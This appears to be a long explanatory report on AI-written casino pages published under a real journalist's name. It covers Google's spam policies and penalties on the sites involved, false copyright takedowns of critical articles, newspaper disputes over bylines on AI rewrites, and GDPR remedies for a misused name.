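Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) defines third-party content to include work by freelancers and anyone else the site does not employ directly, so even Touati's articles on comic books would count. They would not break the rule, because Google allows freelance work and affiliate links unless the aim is to exploit the site's ranking. The rule is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the page.

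The rule is less clear when a site's new owner changes its subject. The owner could argue that casino guides by its own staff are first-party content, and Google's policy page does not discuss that case. But in 2024 Google said it had reviewed partial ownership and other "complex business arrangements", and that such content remained third-party however involved the host was. It also said it would not simply accept a site's own account of how it produced a page. Buying a site is therefore not a safe defence. According to Waugh, Google penalised Techopedia for reputation abuse after Clickout took it over.

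Clickout's denial that it owns Esports Insider would weaken this defence further. If another company owned the site and Clickout supplied the casino pages, those pages would plainly be third-party content.

In August 2026 Google published more detailed guidance, which gives more weight to the host's editorial control. Reviewers now consider whether a page matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google gives two examples. It would probably take no action against a news site that starts a cooking section with affiliate links and names the freelancer who writes it. It would probably act against a business publication that carries a copied article with links to a shop selling cannabis oil and names neither an author nor an editor.

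A named author therefore counts in a page's favour, but reviewers also look for signs that the stated author is not the real one. A false byline could help a casino page pass a review until the person named objects publicly. Google had not yet published the guidance in July, so it can't be why Touati's name was on the German pages then.

### Scaled content abuse

Scaled content abuse means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help readers. Google applies the rule to unoriginal content of little value "no matter how it's created". One of its examples is using generative AI to make many pages without adding anything useful, but the rule does not forbid AI writing in itself. A site could also break it by publishing large numbers of worthless casino articles written entirely by people.

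The rule applies regardless of who owns the site. A new owner can change the site's subject without breaking the rule, but can't fill the site with mass-produced pages that are no use to anyone. Google also lists creating several sites to hide the scale of the content as a violation. That might describe a network whose owner rarely puts its name on its sites, but Google would have to conclude that the owner created them to hide the scale.

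### Expired domain abuse

Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings with pages of little value. Google's examples include casino content on a former elementary school's site. This counts as abuse whether a person or a machine wrote the pages.

This rule comes closest to forbidding a change of owner and subject, but it covers only expired web addresses. An address expires when its owner forgets or neglects to renew the registration, according to Practical Ecommerce. GamesHub and Gambling Insider were working publications when they changed hands, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

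It may apply to two charity sites that Waugh describes. In March 2026 the Charlie Gard Foundation's website had a page on the "Best non-Gamstop casinos in Britain today", and a site set up by the road safety charity Brake sent visitors to online casinos. Waugh does not say whether the addresses had lapsed or who took them over.

Buying a live news site and turning it into a casino guide therefore does not automatically break any of the three rules. But Google says it may also penalise spam practices that its policies do not describe.

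### Manual actions and appeals

Google looks for violations with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. A reviewer's manual action can lower the affected pages in search results or remove them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining manual actions*). Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its service for people who run websites. Outsiders don't see the notice, so reporters usually have to rely on a source or on what they can find in search.

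De-indexing, or removal from Google's search results, is the harshest penalty. A site normally appears when someone searches for its exact name, so its absence strongly suggests removal. Automated systems can also remove sites, so absence does not prove that a person imposed the penalty.

To appeal, the owner sends Google a reconsideration request. In site reputation cases, Google says that adding a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines to leave a page out, does not lift the penalty by itself, and the owner still has to reply and explain what has changed. Moving the pages to another section of the same site doesn't solve the problem either, and Google may treat it as an attempt to get round the rules.

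A company with many sites could move casino guides from a penalised site to another established site that still ranks, though this can create the same violation there. Google can impose wider penalties for such moves, but only if it notices that the sites are connected.

### Techopedia and Esports Insider

Penalties are not always permanent. Techopedia recovered from its first one, in late 2024, before Google penalised it again. Waugh dates the second penalty to December without giving a year, but it was probably 2024, since Clickout had moved Touati to two other sites by August 2025. If so, the recovery lasted weeks at most. In March 2026 a search for Techopedia's name still did not find the site, although it had become a technology site again, with little content.

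Google tightened the site reputation rule on 19 November 2024, between the likely dates of the first and second penalties. The change may have contributed to the second penalty, but Google has not explained either penalty.

The Esports Radar learned from a source close to the situation that Google had manually penalised Esports Insider, and named site reputation abuse as the most likely reason. A weakness of that explanation is that Google says a manual action under this rule affects only the offending section of a site, yet Esports Insider vanished even from searches for its own name.

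Google may have used a different rule or imposed a wider penalty for repeated violations. When Waugh asked about the removals, a Google spokesperson declined to discuss any particular site, but said the company does not allow anyone to publish large amounts of content mainly to manipulate search rankings. This closely matches the definition of scaled content abuse, which also fits the disappearance of a whole site better. But the statement was general, so it doesn't confirm which rule Google applied.

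The Esports Radar's source also said that the owners did not plan to address the penalty. But Waugh reported that by 19 June Clickout had appealed and Esports Insider ranked first in Britain for "non-gamstop casino".

Waugh does not say when Clickout appealed, what it changed or how Google replied. The ranking is good evidence that the penalty no longer applied to that page, which is strange because a site is supposed to correct the problem before it appeals. Clickout may have removed other pages and persuaded Google that the rest complied. The German site was offline until 14 July, and taking it down could have helped an appeal, but no report links the takedown to one.

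### Videogamer and Gambling Insider

Videogamer had also disappeared from Google by 25 March. The reports do not establish which rule Google applied. The reviews published under invented reporters' names would fit scaled content abuse, and the casino section could also have broken the site reputation rule.

The September 2026 penalty on Gambling Insider is the least documented. Abu-Fadel summarises journalists' accounts of it but does not identify the rule Google applied or how much of the site was affected. A casino guide is less out of place on a gambling publication than on a games site, so the argument for site reputation abuse looks weaker. The articles that appear to be partly AI-written could amount to scaled content abuse if there were many of them and they had little value.

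### Did Press Gazette's investigation cause the removals?

On 30 March, five days after Press Gazette published its investigation of Clickout, it reported that Google had removed some sites "as a result of Press Gazette's reporting" (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*). PPC Land, a marketing news site, also said the investigation led Google to de-index several Clickout sites.

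The dates rule this out for the two sites the reports name. Waugh's investigation of 25 March described Esports Insider and Videogamer as already missing from Google. The Esports Radar had reported the Esports Insider penalty about two weeks earlier and dated it to early March. Touati's account also fits, since by 23 March he had lost his work because of the de-indexing.

Ponsford may have been thinking of Press Gazette's February article about job cuts at Clickout's games sites. The public can report spam to Google, and Vince Nero of BuzzStream told Waugh that Google tends to act quickly once someone exposes a site. But Press Gazette was not the only critic. Yang notes that the search specialist Timothy Malmros Genach had already published a multi-part investigation of Clickout's tactics in 2025, and games reporters had exposed Videogamer's AI-written review in February. Publicity may well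 have played a part, but there is no good reason to credit any single publication.

Google also updated its automated spam systems on 24 March, and PPC Land says the update targeted mass-produced content. The update came too late to explain the penalty on Esports Insider. It probably doesn't explain Videogamer's disappearance either, since Waugh wrote the next day that the site had disappeared "in recent days".

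### The European inquiry into the site reputation rule

While Google was penalising these sites, the European Commission was investigating whether one of Google's rules was too harsh. The Commission opened the inquiry on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the conduct of the largest online platforms. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) explains that the law requires Google to give publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search results.

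The Commission's concern was about news publishers that host material from commercial partners, such as sponsored articles or discount codes. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission calling this a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money. According to Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026), publishers argued that a manual action could wipe out search traffic to sections hosting this material almost overnight. Many had come to rely on the income from it as advertising and subscriptions came under pressure.

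Google argued that the rule protects readers from companies that pay to benefit from a publisher's ranking. Pandu Nayak, its chief scientist for search, called the inquiry misguided. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate* that a German court had already dismissed a similar challenge and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied. The ruling helps Google's case, but the Commission still reached its own view under the Digital Markets Act.

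Much of the dispute is about whether a partner's content counts as the publisher's own if the publisher supervises it. In November 2024 Google said it did not. The publishers had a reasonable complaint, because a newspaper that chooses and checks its discount offers is doing something different from one that rents out part of its website. Google's new guidance, which applies worldwide, largely accepts that distinction.

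Google offered changes to the Commission in May 2026 and announced the outcome on 28 August. Since 30 August, manual actions under the site reputation rule have had no effect on results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says Google will still notify site owners of these penalties and apply them to searches from everywhere else. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) describes this as the first time Google has enforced a spam policy differently based on the searcher's location.

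Within the EEA, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site. Google normally assumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on its site. It drops that assumption for a separated section, and its systems gradually come to rank the section on its own merits, comparing casino pages with other casino pages.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that demotion and separation could lead to much the same ranking. Demotion pushes a page below the position it would otherwise have, while separation removes the boost it gets from the rest of the site. But separation is slower and does not happen automatically, so a casino page could keep earning money in the meantime.

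Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed the change as a "repeal" of the policy. That overstates the change, because Google kept the rule and ended only the effect of its manual penalties in the EEA. The Commission said it would monitor how Google applies the new version. Reuters does not report that the Commission formally closed the case, which it had aimed to conclude within 12 months. A fine for breaking the law could have reached 10% of Google's worldwide annual turnover.

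The change matters more for Clickout in Germany than in Britain, which is outside the EEA. If Google took manual action under this rule today against the casino pages with Touati's name, people searching in Germany could still find them at their usual position, while the full penalty would apply to British searches for non-Gamstop casinos. The change does not cover scaled content abuse, so Google can still remove mass-produced casino pages from German results. Those pages came back online more than six weeks before the change, so it can't explain their return.

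### How a copyright complaint removes a page

Google also removes pages in response to copyright complaints. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, protects online platforms from liability for other people's copyright infringement if they act on complaints. PPC Land explains that Google receives thousands of complaints a day, so it usually removes a page first and reviews the complaint later. The publisher can file a counter-notice, but that process can take weeks or months.

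The article stays on the publisher's website, but people can't find it through Google. That may be enough for someone who wants to bury a report. The complainant doesn't need to win a court case, and it is left to the publisher to get the page restored.

Someone used this procedure against Press Gazette within days of the March investigation. By 30 March, a search for the exact headline no longer found the article. Ponsford traced the removal through the Lumen Database, a public archive of legal complaints to internet companies. The complaint came through the "US Hub" of an unnamed private entity, which he took as a sign that the complaint had originated outside the United States.

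The complaint accused Press Gazette of copying a 2024 article from The Verge, a technology news site, "word for word". The Verge had not made the complaint, although whoever wrote it claimed to own the text and pictures. A follow-up article on the trade site Search Engine Land disappeared after a similar complaint. The search consultant Glenn Gabe said he was surprised that Google had approved the removal, because the complaint made no sense.

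Google restored both articles by 31 March, much sooner than a formal counter-notice would normally allow. Press Gazette had asked Google for comment, and search specialists had complained in public. A freelance journalist with a personal website might have waited much longer.

In June, Google removed a second Press Gazette article from its search results, Waugh's piece about the AI-written football reports. Ponsford (2026) reported on 30 June, in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, that a complainant calling itself "DRF Corp" had accused Press Gazette of copying a Reddit post titled "Casinos Not Gamstop in 2026: The Brutally Honest Truth Before You Deposit". The post was about a month old and has since been removed. Google had restored the article by 2 July.

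For a time, Google's results left out this accurate article, which had also covered Esports Insider's recent top ranking on Google.

In both cases, the supposed original was older than the Press Gazette article, so checking the dates alone would not have revealed the problem with the complaint. Anyone who compared the two texts would have seen it almost immediately. It is not known whether anyone at Google did so before removing either article.

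False complaints could also lower a whole site in Google's results, because Google says it can demote a site after many valid copyright removals. Two complaints that Google soon reversed are unlikely to have had that effect, but a longer campaign might if Google kept accepting the claims.

No source identifies who filed the complaints. Both contain the phrase "copying our entire content word for word, including all images", so the same person may have written them, or two people may have used the same template. Clickout had an interest in hiding the articles, but so did other businesses that promote casinos outside Gamstop. The Reddit post may point to someone in that trade, though anyone looking for an older page on a related subject could have picked it. "DRF Corp" may not be a real company. Neither of Ponsford's reports attributes the complaints to Clickout.

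## How other publishers put real names on AI text

Touati's case is one of several in which a real person's name has appeared on AI-written text. Two websites used the names of journalists who had no dealings with the sites' owners. The American newspaper chain McClatchy claimed the right to put its reporters' names on AI versions of their own stories. The business site Quartz puts one person's name on dozens of stories a day, presumably with that person's agreement.

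### Names taken without asking

The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, was a popular site about Apple products until AOL closed it in 2015. In 2024 a company called Web Orange bought the web address without the old articles and filled the site with AI rewrites of them. That July, the technology site 404 Media reported that the rewrites carried the names of people who had worked for the original TUAW, next to AI-generated portraits. Christina Warren, who had left years earlier, complained publicly when she found her name there. The site then replaced the former writers' names with unfamiliar ones. After Touati complained about the five May articles, their text also stayed online under somebody else's name.

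The Ashland Daily Tidings, an Oregon newspaper, stopped publishing in 2023, but its website came back under new operators. In December 2024 Oregon Public Broadcasting reported that the site was running AI rewrites of other outlets' stories under the names of real journalists. One journalist was a freelancer in Britain who had never worked for the paper.

Warren could expect old colleagues to tell her that TUAW was back, and Touati found his name in use because he looked at a site he used to write for. A journalist in Britain has no reason to read a small Oregon newspaper, so a name taken from far away can stay in use for much longer before its owner notices.

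### What McClatchy's tool does to a story

McClatchy publishes 29 daily newspapers, including the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee, in 14 American states. It was testing AI rewrites before 2026. At the Tacoma News Tribune, reporters noticed a second version of a light story about a golden retriever in a motorcycle sidecar, with whole paragraphs subtly reworded. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) explains that the original told local readers which nearby town the dog lived in, while the AI version was meant to attract clicks from anywhere. Kristine Sherred, the paper's food reporter and a union official, said nobody had told the staff about the test.

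In early 2026 McClatchy began rolling out a "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's model Claude. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes the tool, based on screenshots and accounts of a staff meeting on 17 March. An editor enters the web address of one or more published stories and picks up to five target audiences. The tool then writes a new version of 200 to 1,500 words in the newspaper's house style. It can also produce a bullet-point summary, a video script or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google.

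In April, for example, the Miami Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words about a grocery chain that might retire the scales its customers had used for decades to weigh themselves. Eight days later it published a bullet-point version of 212 words, including a notice about AI and a link to the original.

The tool can also change what a story is about. In CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026), Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Bee and vice chair of its union, says the tool might, for example, take a story about a change in the city's schools and rewrite it with a new headline and angle for parents. This is a bigger change than shortening, because choosing the angle is a large part of a reporter's job.

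Some of the results contain very little news. A reporter at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania had written that a military museum would stay closed for renovation until the following year. According to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, the tool turned this into an article, aimed at people searching over the Memorial Day weekend, that said the museum was still shut.

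### Who gets the credit

The credit on these AI versions varied with each newspaper's union contract, or lack of one.

| Newspaper | Union in early 2026 | Credit on AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times | No | "Reporting by" the reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | Yes | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee | Yes | "Edited by" a named editor, "produced with AI assistance" |

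The Centre Daily Times first used a generic AI byline. McClatchy replaced it with reporters' names in February, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. The NewsGuild is the union representing many of McClatchy's journalists, so it has a side in the dispute.

At the March meeting, Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, said the company had to use the reporters' names to show "authority" with Google, whose changes had greatly reduced publishers' traffic. The AI versions were thus meant to benefit from the reporters' reputations in search.

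Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said that if a contract did not let reporters remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name". If it did, McClatchy would still use their work, but without crediting them. She justified this by saying the work "belongs to us".

McClatchy may well own the stories and be free to rework them, but a byline is also a factual claim about who did the work, and ownership doesn't make that claim true. "Reporting by" is accurate in that the reporter gathered the facts, but readers could easily assume that the reporter also chose the new angle and wording. In *A Newspaper Is Allegedly Slapping Humans' Names on AI Stories*, Pearl illustrates this with his own Gizmodo post, which summarised TheWrap's article. He suggests that TheWrap's reporter would be irked to see the post credited as his reporting, with Pearl's "assistance".

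Vetter also argued that an AI label could be unfair to reporters. She said some reporters at the Wichita Eagle and Raleigh's News & Observer had "substantially" reworked the tool's drafts and chosen to use their ordinary bylines. If the reworking was that extensive, an ordinary byline is reasonable, though readers would not learn that AI wrote the first draft.

McClatchy was also making its use of AI less visible. On 7 April the tool stopped automatically adding an AI notice to its Google explainers, so reporters had to add one by hand. That month the company took down the AI guidelines on the Herald's website.

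### The reporters who withheld their bylines

The Sacramento Bee's union learned of the tool on 20 March, after editors asked some reporters to work on its output. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that 31 of the union's 35 members signed a letter to management a week later. They invoked a contract clause that lets reporters withhold their bylines in advance from stories they object to. On 1 April the executive editor, Chris Fusco, confirmed that the Bee would not put reporters' names on the tool's stories.

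Reporters at other unionised papers made the same demand. By October, many newsrooms had agreed and were using editors' names instead, according to Mills Rodrigo's *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (2026).

Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that the unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee, the Kansas City Star and the Idaho Statesman, along with the Washington State NewsGuild, also filed grievances, formal complaints that an employer has broken a contract. They alleged that McClatchy had failed to give advance notice of a major technological change. This complaint is narrower than the one about names, because a union could win it and still have no say over the credit line.

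The unions mainly argued, as Lange told CapRadio, that the company knew the public trusted reporters and was using their credibility to support a tool they did not believe in. Lange had covered traffic deaths since 2024 and talked to many bereaved families, and she also did not want to ask them to trust her when her employer might feed the story to a chatbot.

Reporters also feared that readers would blame them for the tool's mistakes. In East Idaho News' *Idaho Statesman journalists walk off the job*, the reporter Noah Daly says that readers attribute the tool's errors to the person named. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Statesman, said colleagues worried that keeping their names off AI stories would make them fall behind in page views, which managers tracked.

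In April the Bee published an AI version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against a congressman. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) found that one sentence had mixed up the experiences of different women. The original reporters had reviewed the text, as McClatchy's policy requires, but missed the mistake. The Bee removed the line without publishing a correction.

Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, disputed that account. He said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Confusion over who said what is still serious in a story about sexual assault, even if every statement is genuine.

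The New York Times was more open about its AI error. One of its reporters had presented words from an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The paper published a correction and acknowledged that the reporter should have checked. That reporter had chosen to use the tool, whereas the Bee's reporters had to check a rewrite they had not asked for.

### McClatchy's case for the tool

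A labour negotiator for McClatchy told the Bee's union that the tool saves journalists from writing alternate versions by hand, which leaves more time for original reporting. Executives called it "Grammarly on steroids", after the writing assistant. Nelson said it could find audiences and angles that reporters had missed, and that some of its versions were better than the originals. He also said, "We need more stories and we need more inventory."

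The AI versions attract readers. What's New in Publishing, drawing on reporting by Mark Keierleber, says the tool wrote four of McClatchy's five most-read articles in April. The company also said it had 35 more reporting positions than a year earlier. But its revenue was down $34 million over the year, and digital subscriptions had begun to fall. Several journalists told Keierleber that checking the tool's output had added to their work.

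The tool could be good for local news if cheap traffic pays for reporters, but that is a reason to publish the AI versions and doesn't explain why they need a reporter's name. Executives justified the names with Nelson's point about Google and Vetter's objection to giving AI the credit for reporters' work. A link to the original story and a credit like the Miami Herald's would largely answer Vetter's objection, because they show readers that the facts came from a real reporter.

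Some newsrooms have AI write from material that their reporters gather. At the Cleveland Plain Dealer, an AI "rewrite desk" drafts stories for reporters. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees its daily work, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters file as many stories as before and have an extra day a week for reporting. She calls the result "the work of a real reporter". Her argument is fairly convincing for the reporting, but it doesn't settle whether readers should know that AI wrote the sentences.

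### New contracts, layoffs and Project Catalyst

Journalists at four Washington newspapers and the Idaho Statesman held a one-day strike on 26 May over pay and AI. During the negotiations, McClatchy wanted to keep the right to make AI impersonations of reporters for photos, podcasts and videos. The three-year contract that followed rules this out, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). The contract also requires the company to tell readers when it uses AI-generated content, bars it from replacing staff with AI, and protects union members from discipline for a chatbot's mistakes.

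In May, all seven journalists at the Centre Daily Times asked McClatchy to recognise their union. In August they ratified a contract that lets them withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty, according to The NewsGuild's *Centre Daily Times journalists of Central Pennsylvania win first contract*. They did not have that choice in March under Vetter's rule.

On 10 September McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications, including many reporters whose new contracts had given them more control over their names weeks earlier. The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) puts this at about 40% of the McClatchy staff it represents. An anonymous person close to the decision told the New York Times that AI was not the reason and cited "business performance in some areas". Lange told Columbia Journalism Review that her contract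 prevents AI from "directly" causing layoffs, a word she said leaves a lot of wiggle room.

McClatchy's executives then presented a plan called Project Catalyst at an online staff meeting on 6 November. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) describes the presentation from a recording. Paid digital subscribers had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors by 39%. The executives said local journalism was no longer a viable business model and that AI agents would take over repeated tasks. The company is launching four sites about crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport, with AI-generated articles and sponsored content.

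At the November meeting, McClatchy's chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, said the plan would provide cash "to keep the business afloat". This is in some tension with the company's earlier statement to the Idaho union that an inability to pay wages had not caused the layoffs. Both statements could be true if McClatchy can pay its staff now but expects to struggle later. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*, adds that debt payments consume much of the company's profit.

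Published accounts of the meeting mention no new byline policy, and no report gives the outcome of the grievances. McClatchy did not respond to Keierleber's requests for comment. The dispute over names therefore appears to have ended differently from paper to paper. Reporters can withhold their bylines where their contract allows it, but there is no sign that McClatchy has dropped Vetter's rule at other papers.

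### One name on 50 stories a day at Quartz

On 8 October 2026, a single writer's name appeared on at least 52 Quartz articles, on subjects from dog breeds to the stock market. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, estimates the output at around 20,000 words a day, or about 385 words an article. In an eight-hour day, the writer would have to finish an article about every nine minutes.

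Nobody could research and write a story in that time, though a person could read a draft and fix obvious mistakes. Waugh found that most of the articles are rewritten from other sources. Made by Humans, Press Gazette's own checking product, scored one Quartz feature as 100% AI-written. One feature's score is weak evidence about the other articles, but the volume alone makes heavy AI use very likely.

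The writer appears to be a digital marketing expert. Quartz's website has no portrait, biography or email address for them, which makes it hard for readers to report errors. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025. Waugh has the impression that Redbrick cares more about Quartz's newsletters, which seem to contain original journalism, than about its website.

Quartz had earlier published AI stories under the house byline "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", according to the publishing-software company Eidosmedia, which cites TechCrunch. That byline was vague but did not suggest that one person had written everything. Like the Centre Daily Times, Quartz switched from a generic credit to a real name, which makes the stories look more like ordinary journalism even if a machine still does most of the writing.

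An editor can publish many articles with AI and still have time to check them. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, used AI to produce more than 600 articles in eight months, or about two and a half a day. He told Adami in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties* that he uses it for transcripts and outlines, and that he came to trust it more once he could click through to its sources. He has time to do that at his current pace, but wouldn't if he were publishing 52 articles a day.

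### What each byline promises

Readers generally take a byline to mean that the person named reported the story, wrote it, checked it and will answer for any errors. These cases differ in which of those things are true of the person named.

| Credit | Who reported | Who wrote | Who checked | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUAW and Ashland Daily Tidings | Not the person named | AI | Unknown | Nobody a reader could identify |
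| Centre Daily Times, "Reporting by" | The person named, for the original story | AI | A human reviewer, under company policy | Unclear, but readers may blame the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee, "Edited by" | A reporter not named in the credit | AI | The editor named, sometimes with the original reporters | The editor named |
| Quartz | Mostly other outlets | Apparently AI for the most part | Unknown | The person named, who lists no contact details |
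| Touati's articles, by his account | Not Touati | AI, in his view | Not Touati | Nobody named on the page |

The Miami Herald's wording is probably the most informative of McClatchy's credits, because readers learn both that AI produced the text and whose reporting it used. Even an accurate credit could harm a reporter if the AI version is wrong, so a right to refuse it still matters. The Media Copilot, which published Abu-Fadel's article, lists its AI writer, "The Copilot", as the author and Abu-Fadel as the editor. Readers can see that AI wrote the draft and that a person is responsible for it.

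If Touati's account is right, none of the four promises held for his byline. He had not reported or written the articles, and he could not have checked or corrected them because he had lost access to the system in March. McClatchy's reporters had at least gathered the facts in the stories that carried their names. A reader misled by one of the casino pages would have blamed Touati.

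## What a writer can do when a publisher misuses their name

Touati lives in Sweden, Finixio is a British company, many of the managers appeared to be in Malta, and the 28 casino pages are in German. Sweden, Britain, Malta and Germany all have laws that could cover a false byline, but those laws protect different interests and are enforced by different regulators and courts. Published reports mention no ruling, regulator's decision or settlement in his case, so any view of how these laws apply to it is legal analysis, and a court could disagree.

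Touati started with data protection law, which is usually the cheapest option because a writer can use it without a lawyer. Waugh calls his complaint of 2 June a "GDPR claim" but doesn't say which rights he relied on, what he asked for beyond the removal of his name, or whether he also complained to a regulator.

### Why a byline is personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and lists names as an example of an identifier. A common name alone may not identify someone, but Touati's name does identify him on a site he used to write for. The claim that he wrote an article is therefore information about him, even if it is false.

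The GDPR puts most of its duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data, whether or not they own the website. So Clickout's denial that it owns Esports Insider, which Abu-Fadel reports, wouldn't settle who is responsible for the bylines. If Clickout's staff decided what the German site published and under whose name, Clickout was probably a controller. If two companies made those decisions together, Touati could use his rights against either.

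A recent ruling makes it harder for websites to avoid this responsibility. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that Russmedia, which ran a Romanian classifieds site, was a controller of the personal data in a user's advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concludes in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) that the same principles can apply to social media platforms that spread personal content in their own interest. The ruling concerned much more sensitive information than a byline, but a company that publishes its own casino guides has less reason than a classifieds site to say that somebody else was responsible.

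The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. They must also be able to show that they comply, which helps a writer who can't see inside the publishing system. The GDPR also gives the writer several rights.

| Right | What a writer can ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data about them and any available information on where it came from | It may not reveal which employee entered the name |
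| Correction (Article 16) | An accurate byline | It covers the writer's own data, not someone else's |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Removal of the name, for example if the publisher had no lawful reason to use it | Freedom of expression can outweigh it |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to any use that the publisher justifies by its "legitimate interests" | The publisher can continue if it shows compelling grounds |
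| Compensation (Article 82) | Money for financial loss or distress | The writer has to prove the harm and its cause |

A publisher would struggle to justify putting Touati's name on work he didn't do. It has a much better case for keeping his name on articles he did write, because readers have an interest in knowing who wrote them, so he probably could not use these rights to remove every trace of himself from Clickout's sites.

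Touati could also use the right of access to try to find out how his name got onto the casino pages. In 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice ruled that people can obtain the dates and purposes of searches of their records, but not normally the names of the employees who made them. By the same reasoning, Touati could ask when somebody added his name to each page and for what purpose. The answer might show whether somebody chose his name or it was filled in by default.

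### What the June complaint achieved

A controller normally has one month to respond to a request, or up to three months if it is complex. The ordinary deadline for a request made on 2 June was 2 July, and Clickout had taken Touati's name off the five articles by 9 July. A court case would almost certainly have taken longer and cost him more.

The complaint did not keep his name off the casino pages that appeared on 14 July. If he had asked only about the five articles, Clickout could have done everything he requested and still broken the law over the 28 pages, because the duty of accuracy does not depend on a request. In a broader complaint, he could have asked the company to search all its sites for his name, remove it from anything he hadn't written and stop using it on new articles. He could also have asked for a copy of the relevant records, which would have made it harder for the company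 to say later that it knew about only five articles.

Touati could also do little about the new byline on the five articles. If the second writer didn't write them either, that person has the same rights Touati had, but Touati can't normally use those rights on that person's behalf.

Touati could still seek compensation. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case against Austria's postal service, that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to money. The claimant has to show actual harm, though the harm need not be serious. Touati told Waugh that he felt "exploited", which is some evidence of distress, but an award for that alone would probably be small. He would have a larger claim if an editor had turned him down after seeing the casino pages, but no report mentions this happening.

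### Whether a casino guide counts as journalism

Ordinary reporting could become impossible if data protection law let everyone in a news story have their name deleted. Article 85 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore requires each country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary, countries can exempt journalism from most of the GDPR, including the duty of accuracy and the rights of access, correction, erasure and objection.

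Clickout could argue that its casino guides are journalism. In a 2008 case about a Finnish company that published people's tax data, the Court of Justice held that journalism can include any activity whose sole aim is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, even if the publisher makes a profit. Affiliate income therefore doesn't rule the guides out, but a page that exists mainly to send customers to a casino does not have disclosure as its sole aim.

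Countries have written the exemption differently. Sweden's data protection act exempts journalism from most of the GDPR, with no case-by-case test of whether the publisher needs the exemption. In Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, a publisher is exempt from a rule only if it reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that following the rule would be incompatible with journalism. The GDPR's introductory text points to the law of the controller's own country, so a British or Maltese company could not choose Sweden's version.

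The British exemption would probably not protect Clickout even if a court accepted that the guides were journalism, because Clickout could correct the byline and still publish the same advice about baccarat.

In Germany, the exemption can also affect where a complaint goes, because a state media authority may supervise a media company instead of the usual data protection office (*Auskunftsanspruch gegenüber Medienunternehmen*, 2021). Kahl and von Bernuth discuss such a case there, in which the data protection officer of North Rhine-Westphalia's media authority issued a decision after somebody complained about a refusal to disclose their data. Somebody complaining about a German casino page might therefore first have to find out whether the site counts as media.

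### Why a cross-border complaint is slow

Touati can complain to the regulator in the country where he lives or works, or where the breach took place. The simplest choice is Sweden's data protection authority. The next steps depend on where the controller has its main base.

If a Maltese company ran the site, Malta's regulator would normally lead the investigation and send a draft decision to the other regulators involved, which could object to it. The Swedish authority would stay in contact with Touati, so he would not have to complain in several countries. Each exchange between regulators would add time, though.

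If Finixio was the only controller and had no office in the EU, there would be no lead regulator, and the EU's version of the GDPR might not apply at all. That version covers foreign companies when they use people's data in connection with offering those people goods or services in the EU, or with monitoring their behaviour there. The site offered casino guides to German readers, but Touati was a former supplier, not a reader it was trying to attract. Britain's version covers companies established in Britain wherever the affected person lives, so he could complain to the British regulator instead.

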